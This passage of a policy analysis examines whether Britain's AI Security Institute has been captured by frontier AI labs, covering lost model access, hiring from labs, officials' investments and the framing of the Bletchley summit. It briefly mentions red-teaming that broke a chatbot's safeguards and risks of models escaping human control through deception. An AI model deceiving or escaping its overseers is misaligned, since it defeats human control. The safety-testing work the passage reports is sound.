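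Dünya's report draws attention to another possible motive. Anthropic withheld the next version less than a month after the Institute published its finding about Mythos 5, which could have been retaliation. No source has reported that it was, and the rest of the evidence is against it. Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, including many that had never criticised it. OpenAI let the Institute test Astra although the August report had embarrassed OpenAI too. Nor was Anthropic avoiding scrutiny in general. On 9 September it promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside body that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even so, testers at the Institute could see the order of events and could not be certain whether it was retaliation, so a coincidence can raise an official's estimate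 of p as much as a real punishment would.

The charge of cognitive capture depends heavily on who made the decision. If Anthropic made it freely, the episode shows that a lab can take away the Institute's access with few immediate consequences for itself, which supports the first half of the critics' argument. The critics would still have to show that officials' beliefs had changed. If the White House made it, good relations with the labs could not have protected the Institute's access, because the labs were not free to grant it. Officials would then have less reason to soften a report to please a lab and more reason to avoid offending Washington. Such American influence could badly distort British policy, but it would not be capture by an industry. On the evidence so far, American pressure is more likely to have been the main cause, with Anthropic at least willing to go along.

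TNW collected reactions from several commentators, who interpreted the episode according to what they already wanted from the Institute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relied on the Institute for more than two years "unserious". He argued that the US government sees its lead in AI as a security asset and may regard foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety because he thought the British body had more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for artists' rights, said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

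### A legal right to test

Under Newton-Rex's remedy, a company would have to provide its next model whatever the Institute said about the current one, so p would fall close to zero and officials could publish as they saw fit. Labour's 2024 election manifesto made a similar promise, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In January 2025 the government said it would publish a consultation shortly, according to the Society for Computers and Law. By that December it had not introduced a bill, and Narayan was still describing legislation as a possibility in August 2026. The labs probably don't worry much about legislation that ministers have threatened for two years without acting.

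In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, called for a new law and an independent oversight body. It pointed out that no British regulator could test an AI system before release or block the release of a dangerous one, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models, or any action when the government and a company disagreed about a model's safety.

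The second committee wants a separate regulator to hold the legal powers, so that the Institute can remain a technical partner that the labs talk to freely. This separation may be hard to maintain. If the regulator blocked a launch because of the Institute's findings, the lab would have good reason to be more guarded with the Institute next time. But the lab could still be required to hand over the model, which would leave the Institute better off than it was in September 2026.

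A more serious limitation of a British law is that, as the committee notes, most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament can set conditions for selling a product in Britain, so it could perhaps have required Anthropic to let the Institute test Fable 5.1, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. And if the US government forbade the company to share a model that Britain had ordered it to share, the company would have to break American law or leave the British market. The AI clause that the British government added to its cyber-security bill that October faces the same problem, whatever its final wording.

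The European Union has gone further than Britain. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model on the EU market, demand access to it and fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. In April, before the powers took effect, Farrell argued that Britain had expert testers close to the Prime Minister but lacked enforcement powers, while the EU would soon have those powers but lacked comparable expertise. The EU's AI Office had advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and still had not filled the post.

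A large market and a strict law do not automatically give a government's technical experts early access to models. ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The British Institute had tested Mythos 5 months earlier without any legal powers. This is a poor test of the AI Act, because the new powers belong to the Commission, not ENISA, and were barely a month old. The Act may also not cover a model available only to American organisations.

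Only the United States can easily compel the American labs, and its experience suggests a different danger. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the additional job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it hard to consider the center a neutral third party. When the US government decided to restrict the Institute's access in September 2026, the request reportedly came from a White House office. The administration has also declined to publish its AI security framework, though Semafor reports that groups on both left and right have asked it to do so.

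The American tester is part of the government with the most power over the labs, but it has lost independence from that government. The British Institute could also lose independence if it were given legal powers, especially now that it belongs to the Cabinet Office and ministers badly want investment in AI. A right of access alone would mainly shift leverage from the companies to ministers. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring the Institute to publish its findings within a fixed time, with narrow exceptions for dangerous details, and by letting it report directly to MPs.

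Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" could in principle overcome the problem of jurisdiction by committing the G20 to letting independent experts check how developers manage risk. It would need American agreement, but Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" in September, according to Business Standard.

### More money, and testing after release

In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million of public money. This can pay for computers, specialists and research that doesn't need a lab's permission, such as work on models with public weights. It can also strengthen the Institute's position, because a lab is more likely to share a model with testers who find faults that its own staff missed. But funding does not give the Institute a right to access a lab's models. The Institute started with £100 million and about ten times the budget of its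 American counterpart, and its access was in doubt even while Bloomberg was still describing it as the best-funded body of its kind.

Testing after release would make the Institute less dependent on companies' goodwill, because testers could buy access as customers and publish what they find without asking for another favour. They could also examine the version that people use. The drawback is delay, since anyone who wants to misuse the model gets it on the same day as the testers.

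Customers also get less access than official testers do. Someone with an ordinary account for Fable 5.1 would face the stricter safeguards on cyber-security and biology, and might learn little about what the shared underlying model could do without them. A tester who tried hard to bypass those safeguards could lose the account, unless the company switched off its automatic bans, as OpenAI did for the Institute in 2025. Testing after release is therefore more useful for checking how well safeguards work and studying everyday harms than for measuring the dangerous abilities that the Institute most wants to know about.

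It would not help with a model that a company never puts on general sale. Anthropic restricted both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 because of what they could do, and other labs may treat their most dangerous models the same way. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the Commons committee wants safeguards to apply while companies are developing a system. For those models the Institute would need either the company's consent or a law that covers work inside the labs, and most of that work happens in the United States.

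## Recruitment and advice from the labs

Access to a model is of little use without people who know how to test it, and in 2023 many of the best qualified worked for the labs. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, Hogarth wrote that the hardest part of building the Taskforce had been persuading leading researchers to join the government.

Someone from a lab can be very useful to the government and still bring the lab's assumptions. Suppose a researcher has spent five years measuring whether models can help people make weapons, then joins the civil service and has to plan its first tests. She will probably begin with the tests she knows how to run, describe the results in the terms she is used to, and recommend people she has worked with when she needs colleagues. Officials who can't check her reasoning may defer to her because of her reputation, as Kwak's theory of cultural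 capture predicts.

Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, had a great deal of freedom when he arrived. He recalls in *Why I joined AISI* that he asked what he would work on, since other people were already covering evaluations. Someone answered "What do you think?", so he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He later spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, which are structured arguments that people can keep a given system under control. His experience leading safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably influenced his list, but the Institute's founding paper had already named loss of control as a subject.

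### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June 2023, when the department had one full-time researcher, to 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. In his third report, Hogarth called this total the "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

Even the starting figure is approximate. Hogarth dated the arrival of that researcher, Rajkumar, to April 2023, but UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years by August 2024. He may have worked there part-time before April 2023, in which case the department had slightly more AI expertise early that year than Hogarth's account suggests.

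Hogarth described the rise from 50 to 150 years of combined experience as tripling the research team's capacity. But the total is the same for ten people with two years each as for one person with twenty. The ten can run more tests at once, while the veteran may know better which tests are worth running. By February 2024 the Institute had hired 23 technical researchers. If the 168 years of experience were theirs alone, they averaged just over seven years each. Seven years earlier no company had released anything like ChatGPT, so the total probably includes a lot of research on older and smaller systems.

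The Institute could raise this figure by hiring long-serving AI researchers from any employer. An employment lawyer or an expert on discrimination in policing would presumably add nothing to it, although the Institute had promised to study harms to society. The measure therefore favours a kind of expertise that the labs have in abundance.

The reports do not divide the 168 years of experience between company and university work, so they do not show how much of it came from the labs. Critics would have a much stronger case if 120 of those years came from the labs than if 30 did. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth listed some of the researchers' earlier workplaces: DeepMind, Microsoft and three research groups outside the big companies (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). He gave no numbers for any of them.

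### Who the Taskforce hired and consulted

The three progress reports name most of the senior people and outside partners. The table groups them by where they had worked.

| Background | Person or organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung | Expert on safety protocols and governance, from October 2023 |
| Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Geoffrey Irving | Research director, announced in February 2024 |
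| OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano | Advisory board |
| University of Oxford | Yarin Gal | Research director, while remaining at Oxford |
| University of Oxford, and work with DeepMind | Chris Summerfield | Research director for effects on society |
| University of Cambridge | David Krueger | Helped plan the research before Bletchley; had left by February 2024 |
| Humane Intelligence, and earlier Twitter | Rumman Chowdhury | Worked on effects on society; had left by February 2024 |
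| University of Montreal and the research institute Mila | Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board |
| National security | Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security | Advisory board |
| Medicine | Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board |
| Downing Street and the Cabinet Office | Ollie Ilott | Director |
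| Technology investment | Ian Hogarth; Matt Clifford | Chair; vice-chair of the advisory board |
| AI safety organisations | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research | Partners by October 2023 |
| Security, consulting and policy research | Trail of Bits, Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND | Partners by October 2023 |
| Public participation and open-source software | Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined | Partners by October 2023 |

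At least four of the 15 people in the table had worked at or with one of the three labs. Leung, Irving and Christiano had been at OpenAI, and Summerfield had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. The labs look more important among the people leading the research. Of the six research leaders across the three reports, at least three (Leung, Irving and Summerfield) had worked at or with the labs. After Krueger and Chowdhury left, it was at least three out of four. By May 2026 Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, was also advising the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, on AI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Ilott and Adam Beaumont, then the interim director, came from the civil service and GCHQ.

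Hogarth explained the two departures in his third report. Krueger was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy after six months of helping to set up the organisation. Chowdhury and the Institute had agreed to find other ways of working together, "in part" so she could concentrate on her other projects. There may have been other reasons, and this is only Hogarth's account. Her departure matters for the charge of capture because she specialised in the social harms of AI and came from outside the labs. Summerfield, the neuroscientist who took over the work on society, had closer ties to the industry through DeepMind.

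Some of the partners also knew the labs well. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work for the security firm Trail of Bits, had earlier worked for OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of its programming model Codex. The Institute could therefore pick up a lab's testing methods from a contractor without hiring anyone from a lab. Four of the 11 partners in October 2023 were organisations devoted to AI safety, and their researchers may share many of the labs' safety teams' views while distrusting the companies.

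The advisory board had a doctor and several security officials but nobody from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) noted that the Trades Union Congress set up its own AI taskforce that same week. A shortage of people who understand how models work cannot explain these omissions, since a board with room for a doctor also has room for a union official.

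Personal networks helped with recruitment. After a trip to San Francisco, Hogarth wrote in October 2023 that AI researchers had been "telling their network to join". Others had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce. Personal referrals are a fast way to find capable people, which mattered with a summit weeks away, but people tend to recommend others who think as they do.

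### Hogarth's and Clifford's investments

Hogarth promised in his first report that DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy would cover every appointment, and that the government's standard rules on later jobs would apply to anyone who left. His own appointment was the most obvious test of that promise, because he had invested in Anthropic before becoming chair of the body that would test its models. DSIT's announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe.

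On 12 September 2023 Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) also lists as a witness the head of public policy at Stability AI, another company in which Hogarth had invested. Ten days later the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to ask how the department was handling his conflicts of interest. Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, replied that she and Hogarth had reviewed his holdings in detail and were putting safeguards in place for each one. She refused to publish their signed agreement because it was commercially sensitive.

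DSIT later published the main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT did not consider relevant to the Taskforce's work. He sold the shares at their June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from events after his appointment. He did not sell his stake in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal profit from it. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his other business interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the Institute's scope.

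Selling his Anthropic shares probably cost Hogarth a great deal of money. According to the New York Times article, the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. His own stake would have grown by less, because issuing new shares dilutes existing ones. Hogarth told the paper that he had a mortgage and that the choice was "expensive". The sale is good evidence that he was not in the job to enrich himself through Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about his outlook, since he had thought Anthropic worth backing and selling the shares need not have changed his mind.

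The official record on Clifford is less complete. Clifford says on his website that he led the design of the Taskforce and then the preparations and negotiations for Bletchley. DSIT first published his interests on 10 October 2024, eleven months after the summit. In response to a freedom-of-information request, DSIT cited the "wider public interest" as its reason for publishing them.

DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists dozens of companies, many of them start-ups, but none of the three labs. It sets out detailed conditions for his job as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, which began in January 2025. For example, he could not make new investments in AI companies while in the post, and he had to stay out of public purchasing decisions. The document lists no conditions for his work on the 2023 summit, though the department may have agreed some without publishing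 them.

The list was also incomplete. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, and its register, updated in January 2025, records him as an adviser to the investment firm Hakluyt Capital (ARIA, 2025). The department's record, updated a month later, omits this role. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports that the news site then obtained a fuller list through a freedom-of-information request, showing investments in nearly 500 technology firms.

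Clifford and Hogarth had both invested in Faculty, which became a Taskforce partner in autumn 2023. According to CFOtech UK, Faculty's job was to measure how much language models could help a novice do harm. Clifford still owned Faculty shares in January 2025, when he agreed to try to sell them, and had sold them all by late February. There is no evidence that the shares influenced Faculty's selection. But these private investments in a contractor overlapped more closely with the Taskforce's business than anything in the records about Clifford and the labs.

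The rules are meant to stop officials from profiting or leaking information, so they are better suited to Stigler's kind of capture than to the cognitive kind. An official can declare and sell every share and still see AI as the labs do. The published records cover people whom ministers appointed directly, and they don't show whether a researcher hired from OpenAI, for example, kept any shares in it.

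### From Downing Street to the labs

Three people close to the events of 2023 have since taken jobs at Anthropic. Sunak became a part-time senior adviser there in 2025 and took a similar post at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He said he would give his fees to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed both posts under the rules for former ministers.

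ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that Sunak never met Anthropic alone as Prime Minister, though he met its chief executive at the Downing Street roundtable of 24 May 2023 and may have come across the company at large events. Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office. However, it worried that people might see him as giving the company unfair influence, and barred him from lobbying the British government or initiating contact with it on Anthropic's behalf until July 2026, two years after he left office.

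Sunak had closer contact with OpenAI. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post says that he met OpenAI one-to-one and at roundtables. At one of the meetings it lists, on 13 February 2023, OpenAI demonstrated a model as part of a discussion about using AI in public services. That was over three months before the roundtable and before the Taskforce existed, so a lab had the Prime Minister's attention early, though the record does not mention catastrophic risk.

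Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, left Downing Street in May 2024 and joined Anthropic's external affairs team a year later. He got the job by answering an advertisement. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case notes that he had attended the May 2023 roundtable as an observer. He told the committee that he had not spoken there and had no other dealings with Anthropic while in office. The committee barred him from engaging with the British government on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left Downing Street.

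Clifford's move caused the most trouble. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA pays for Anthropic's products under a commercial licence. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, such as keeping Clifford out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

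Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that the two roles created a "clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA but agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. McDonald ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic during that time and told ARIA to report to the department every fortnight. He also ordered a review of how the department manages conflicts of interest.

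The Next Web found no evidence that Clifford had acted improperly. It also reported a more general concern from Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, who argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution. Clifford knows how Britain negotiated the first summit, and his new job is to deal with governments. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) objected instead that British start-ups would now have to compete with "the UK's best-connected AI lobbyist".

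These moves are weak evidence about 2023. Someone who already agreed with Anthropic might well take a job there, but so might someone Anthropic wanted for his contacts, and Clifford joined almost three years after Bletchley. The donated fees also make a financial motive less likely in Sunak's case. The moves matter more for the future, because today's officials can see that a lab may later employ them. ACOBA considered whether a job might be a reward or give a company an unfair advantage, and had no reason to examine whether the applicant had come to think like the industry. ACOBA closed in October 2025, according to its *Advice* on another of Sunak's posts.

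Others left government for work outside the labs, so listing only the moves to Anthropic would make the pattern look stronger than the full record supports. Rajkumar returned to research and, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, became a vice-chair leading the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave the Institute for family reasons and start a non-profit research organisation.

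### Expertise or capture

The best argument for hiring from the labs is that the government had little choice. It wanted to test frontier models within months, and few people outside the companies had worked on one. Universities could supply some of the skills, as they did with Gal and Krueger. But if the government had hired no one from the labs, it would have known less about the models and might have depended on the labs even more, because it would have had to take their word for what the test results meant.

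Below the senior leadership, the Institute pays at most £145,000 a year, and the New York Times reports that many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Someone who wanted to serve a lab's interests could have earned far more by staying there. Some people in important posts also didn't come from a lab. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and then chose the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

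Irving said he left Google DeepMind partly because he thought progress on safety was too slow. He wrote that most people at the labs mean well but that market forces constantly push them to choose speed over caution. He had also grown uneasy about safety work inside a lab, because it can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. Someone who had adopted a company's view of itself would be unlikely to hold these opinions. He was writing to attract recruits, so he had reason to make the Institute sound like the better choice, but he could have done that without criticising his old employers' incentives.

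Critics can accept all of this and still have a case, because a researcher may distrust the labs' commercial motives while agreeing with their safety teams about which dangers come first. Leung, for example, co-wrote a 2023 paper on how to regulate frontier AI, the subject she had worked on at OpenAI. If most senior researchers learned the field in a few companies and the non-profits around them, they may disagree about how far to trust a lab but never ask whether other experts would have started with different harms. This could narrow the government's view considerably, but it would be hard to call it capture by an industry, because the influence would come from a professional community that extends well beyond the companies.

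The timing of the appointments counts somewhat against the idea that lab recruits set the agenda. Gal and Krueger, both academics, joined in September 2023, and Krueger was to help plan the research. Leung's appointment became public only on 30 October, in the same report that listed the demonstrations for Bletchley. Irving's and Summerfield's appointments became public in February 2024. But the research team already included people from DeepMind and Microsoft in September, and Leung may have started work before Hogarth announced her appointment.

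Comparing staff with one another would give better evidence. The Institute could ask researchers from labs, universities and the intelligence agencies to rank a list of risks separately, before they discuss it. Large differences by background would suggest that careers influence opinions, although people also choose careers that suit the opinions they already have. To address this, the Institute could repeat the exercise after two years and check whether staff who never worked at a lab had moved toward the views of those who had. It could also publish the 168 years broken down by employer, and record where people go when they leave.

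The incentive to please a future employer is also hard to judge from outside. Some staff call their time at the Institute a government "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to go back to industry. A tester who hopes for a job at a lab might go easy on its model, or might attack it as hard as possible, since finding a flaw that the lab's own staff missed is a good way to impress them.

Research on other sectors is of limited help here. A tax office or financial regulator makes many similar decisions, so researchers can check whether officials who later joined a firm had treated it more gently than their colleagues did. The Institute tests a few dozen models from a handful of companies, keeps many of its results private and cannot fine anyone or block a release, so outsiders have very few decisions to compare. If Parliament creates the separate regulator that MPs have proposed, that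 body will make decisions researchers can count. Those decisions would be easier to study if the regulator recorded from the start who made each one and where they had worked before.

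## Who defined the problems the summits addressed

The labs gave the British government access to their models, and some of their researchers left to work for it, but neither fact shows who decided what the government should worry about. The Bletchley summit is a good case for examining that question because officials settled most of its agenda in about two months and left dated documents. They focused the summit on the dangers of the most advanced models, although a summit on AI safety could have dealt with faulty benefit decisions, face recognition, lost jobs or the market power of a few American companies.

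### Where "frontier AI" came from

On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the summit, three of which referred to "frontier AI". Three days later it renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Foundation model" was an academic term from Stanford University, while "frontier AI" came from a discussion in which the labs' staff were prominent.

Two months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had introduced "frontier AI" as its own term for foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave four examples of such abilities: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyber-attacks, and escaping human control through deception.

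Six of the 24 authors listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and a seventh had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. One author came from Microsoft and another from Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. Most of the others were at universities and think tanks. According to the paper, three people contributed writing and research and set its direction. Two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI.

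UK officials may not have been the first to use the word "frontier". Leading companies also chose it for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* notes that the summit's official language echoed the Forum's name. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official introduction to the event, acknowledges that its definition built on others "used by various civil society and corporate actors". Clifford later told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the meaning of frontier AI had been contentious before the summit.

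The word "frontier" makes some questions seem more natural than others. People who start from frontier AI ask what the next model will be able to do, and lab employees know the most about that. Starting from automated decisions leads instead to asking why software rejected someone's application for a flat or a benefit. The best answers to that question come from the applicant, a lawyer and whoever bought the software, which may be old and simple.

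The British government, however, changed the definition of "frontier" AI. Anderljung and colleagues had included only models that might be dangerous, whereas officials included any general-purpose model that matched or exceeded the best existing ones. Officials also let the summit consider some narrow systems with dangerous abilities, though the paper had excluded such systems.

They also ignored the paper's main recommendation. The paper argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and proposed that developers register with regulators and report to them. It also discussed licences for frontier models and a supervisory authority with power to punish violations. Six days after the summit, Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technology, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had no plans for AI legislation.

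So Britain adopted a vocabulary that lab staff had helped to create but left out the regulation proposed alongside it. Some companies may have wanted this outcome, since a company's policy researchers can call for licences while its lobbyists oppose them. The lab staff had also signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

Of the three explanations set out earlier, cognitive capture best fits the choice of name. Officials replaced an academic term they were already using with one from people close to the labs. Fear of losing access doesn't explain this, because no lab was likely to withhold a model over a taskforce's name. But nobody has shown that a company pressed for the change, and borrowing the term doesn't show that officials adopted the industry's interests.

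### A shorter list than the labs' researchers had drawn up

The UK government published its introduction to the summit on 25 September. Officials wrote that the event would focus on misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber-attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to national policy.

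This list was shorter than the one in the July paper, which included tailored disinformation among the dangerous abilities of frontier models. Officials left disinformation out, so they did not simply copy the labs' researchers. A lab might have welcomed the omission, since people already associated disinformation with its products, but no published document shows that a lab asked for it.

The official reason was to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 group of rich democracies, the OECD, the Council of Europe and other international bodies, which already dealt with the wider risks of AI. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* agrees that those processes mostly concentrated on other aspects of AI or included mainly rich countries. Britain chose a subject that other bodies had not taken up and invited China, Kenya, Indonesia and others to discuss it.

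This division of work only makes sense if someone is doing the rest, and Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, doubted that anyone was. Britain's standard for recording how public bodies used algorithms was voluntary, and by Clark's count it had produced six reports in over a year. When he asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election, Mian could not tell him. Mian said that existing regulators were already acting and that the real gap had been in testing frontier models.

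Clark's questions support the critics' complaint that the government neglected present harms, but not their view that dependence on the labs caused the neglect. British ministers had decided to leave those harms to existing regulators before the labs promised access to their models, when that dependence did not yet exist. The labs' agenda may have made it easier for ministers to keep to that decision.

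Officials also published the scope before the main consultations, which limited what anyone outside government could change. They held four main consultation events with universities, learned societies and the technology industry between 11 and 25 October, and heard from hundreds of people and organisations, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* summary of the consultations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* shows that people were asking for a wider scope weeks before the summit, but the introduction still named the same two risks when officials updated it on 31 October.

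On this question, the documents are only weak evidence of cognitive capture. A narrow agenda suited the labs, but it also suited a host that wanted a small meeting on a subject nobody else had taken up.

### The papers behind the agenda

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the delegates on the risks, thanks eight outside reviewers. William Isaac worked at Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano had earlier worked at OpenAI. But the reviewers also included Yoshua Bengio, the safety engineer John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for attacking exaggerated claims about AI. They were a more varied group than the leaders of the Taskforce's research.

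Reviewers rarely choose the subject of the draft they correct. GO-Science, the office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser, consulted over 50 experts for a companion paper between April and September 2023, starting before Sunak met the three chief executives in May. The finished paper still used what it called the government's "chosen definition" of frontier AI, so experts with other ideas about the subject had to fit their advice to that term.

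The third explanation, agreement on independent evidence, fits these two papers better than it fit the choice of name. Neither paper's list of contributors shows who argued for what, so the agreement cannot be measured.

The companies had much more control over the safety policies that the government asked leading developers to publish before the summit. The government could choose the headings, but only the companies could describe their own procedures. One subject was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a new model exceeds that level. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, under a similar name, in September 2023. The idea became the subject of a roundtable at Bletchley. By May 2024, when 16 companies agreed in Seoul to publish their own risk thresholds, a company's way of managing its own risks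 had become an international format.

The government could hardly have got this information elsewhere, so the episode fits the idea of dependence well. The government also gained from asking, because outsiders can check a company's conduct against a published policy. The roundtable concluded that companies had to improve their policies "in months, not years" and that governments still needed to set standards and regulate.

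The case for holding the summit so soon also relied on the labs' plans. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and that models released in 2024 might cost 10 to 100 times as much. He called the period before their release "the calm before the storm". In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, Hogarth expected a few companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024.

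Officials had no way to verify such plans, and forecasts of rapid progress help a company attract investors. The government relied on the labs' forecasts in 2023, but by 2025 it had its own evidence that progress was fast, because the Institute's tests had found large improvements in models' cyber-security skills.

### Who was in the room

Officials planned for around 100 participants. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that for the session on testing, they invited the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, then added two more. These were Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, a French start-up that officials wanted there because it publishes its models' weights.

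The government needed these companies' consent to test their models, so it had to invite at least the leading ones. That dependence does not explain why so few people came from civil society. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups there came from America and Britain. She told TIME that most important decisions were opaque to these groups "even though we are in the room" (*U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, 2023). Many other groups did not attend, and CSIS reports that most of the civil society organisations in town met separately at the British Library.

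Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between companies worried about extinction and civil society groups worried about present harms. He said the companies worked on bias too, and that the groups on the guest list did not all favour one kind of risk. He was probably right about the range of opinion, but one side could still have had far more seats.

### Ten-minute demonstrations

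The Taskforce's researchers opened the discussions on the first day with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Its outside partners, none of them a frontier lab, had helped prepare the research. Apollo Research, for example, had worked with the Taskforce on how people might lose control of AI systems.

In the demonstration on societal harm, researchers gave a model hints about a user's social class, and it offered less ambitious advice to someone who appeared to be working class. This finding was unflattering to AI companies. Clifford described it to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to rebut reports that the summit had excluded bias as a topic.

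Mian admitted that much of the work had not been peer reviewed. The demonstrations were also meant to persuade. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, Hogarth hoped that they would "raise awareness of frontier AI risk and the need for coordinated action". Wherever the government had learned this view of the problem, it was promoting it to other governments by November.

Still, the demonstrations are the part of the agenda that best fits agreement based on independent evidence. Government staff and outside partners did the work, and the demonstrations included a harm that officials had formally left to other forums. They are only moderately good evidence, because a ten-minute talk did not give outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests.

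### What the roundtables concluded

Eight roundtables met on the first day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains summaries of the discussions that officials and the chairs agreed on. The table pairs a conclusion that a lab could welcome with one that it might resist.

| Subject and chair | A lab could welcome | A lab might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Companies have started to add safeguards | Existing models already make some attacks slightly easier |
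| Unpredictable advances: Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model | Promised benefits do not justify rushing safety tests |
| Loss of control: Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk | Restrictions, or even a pause in some development, may be suitable |
| Integration into society: Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | AI could help to solve global problems | Existing models threaten democracy, civil rights and equality |
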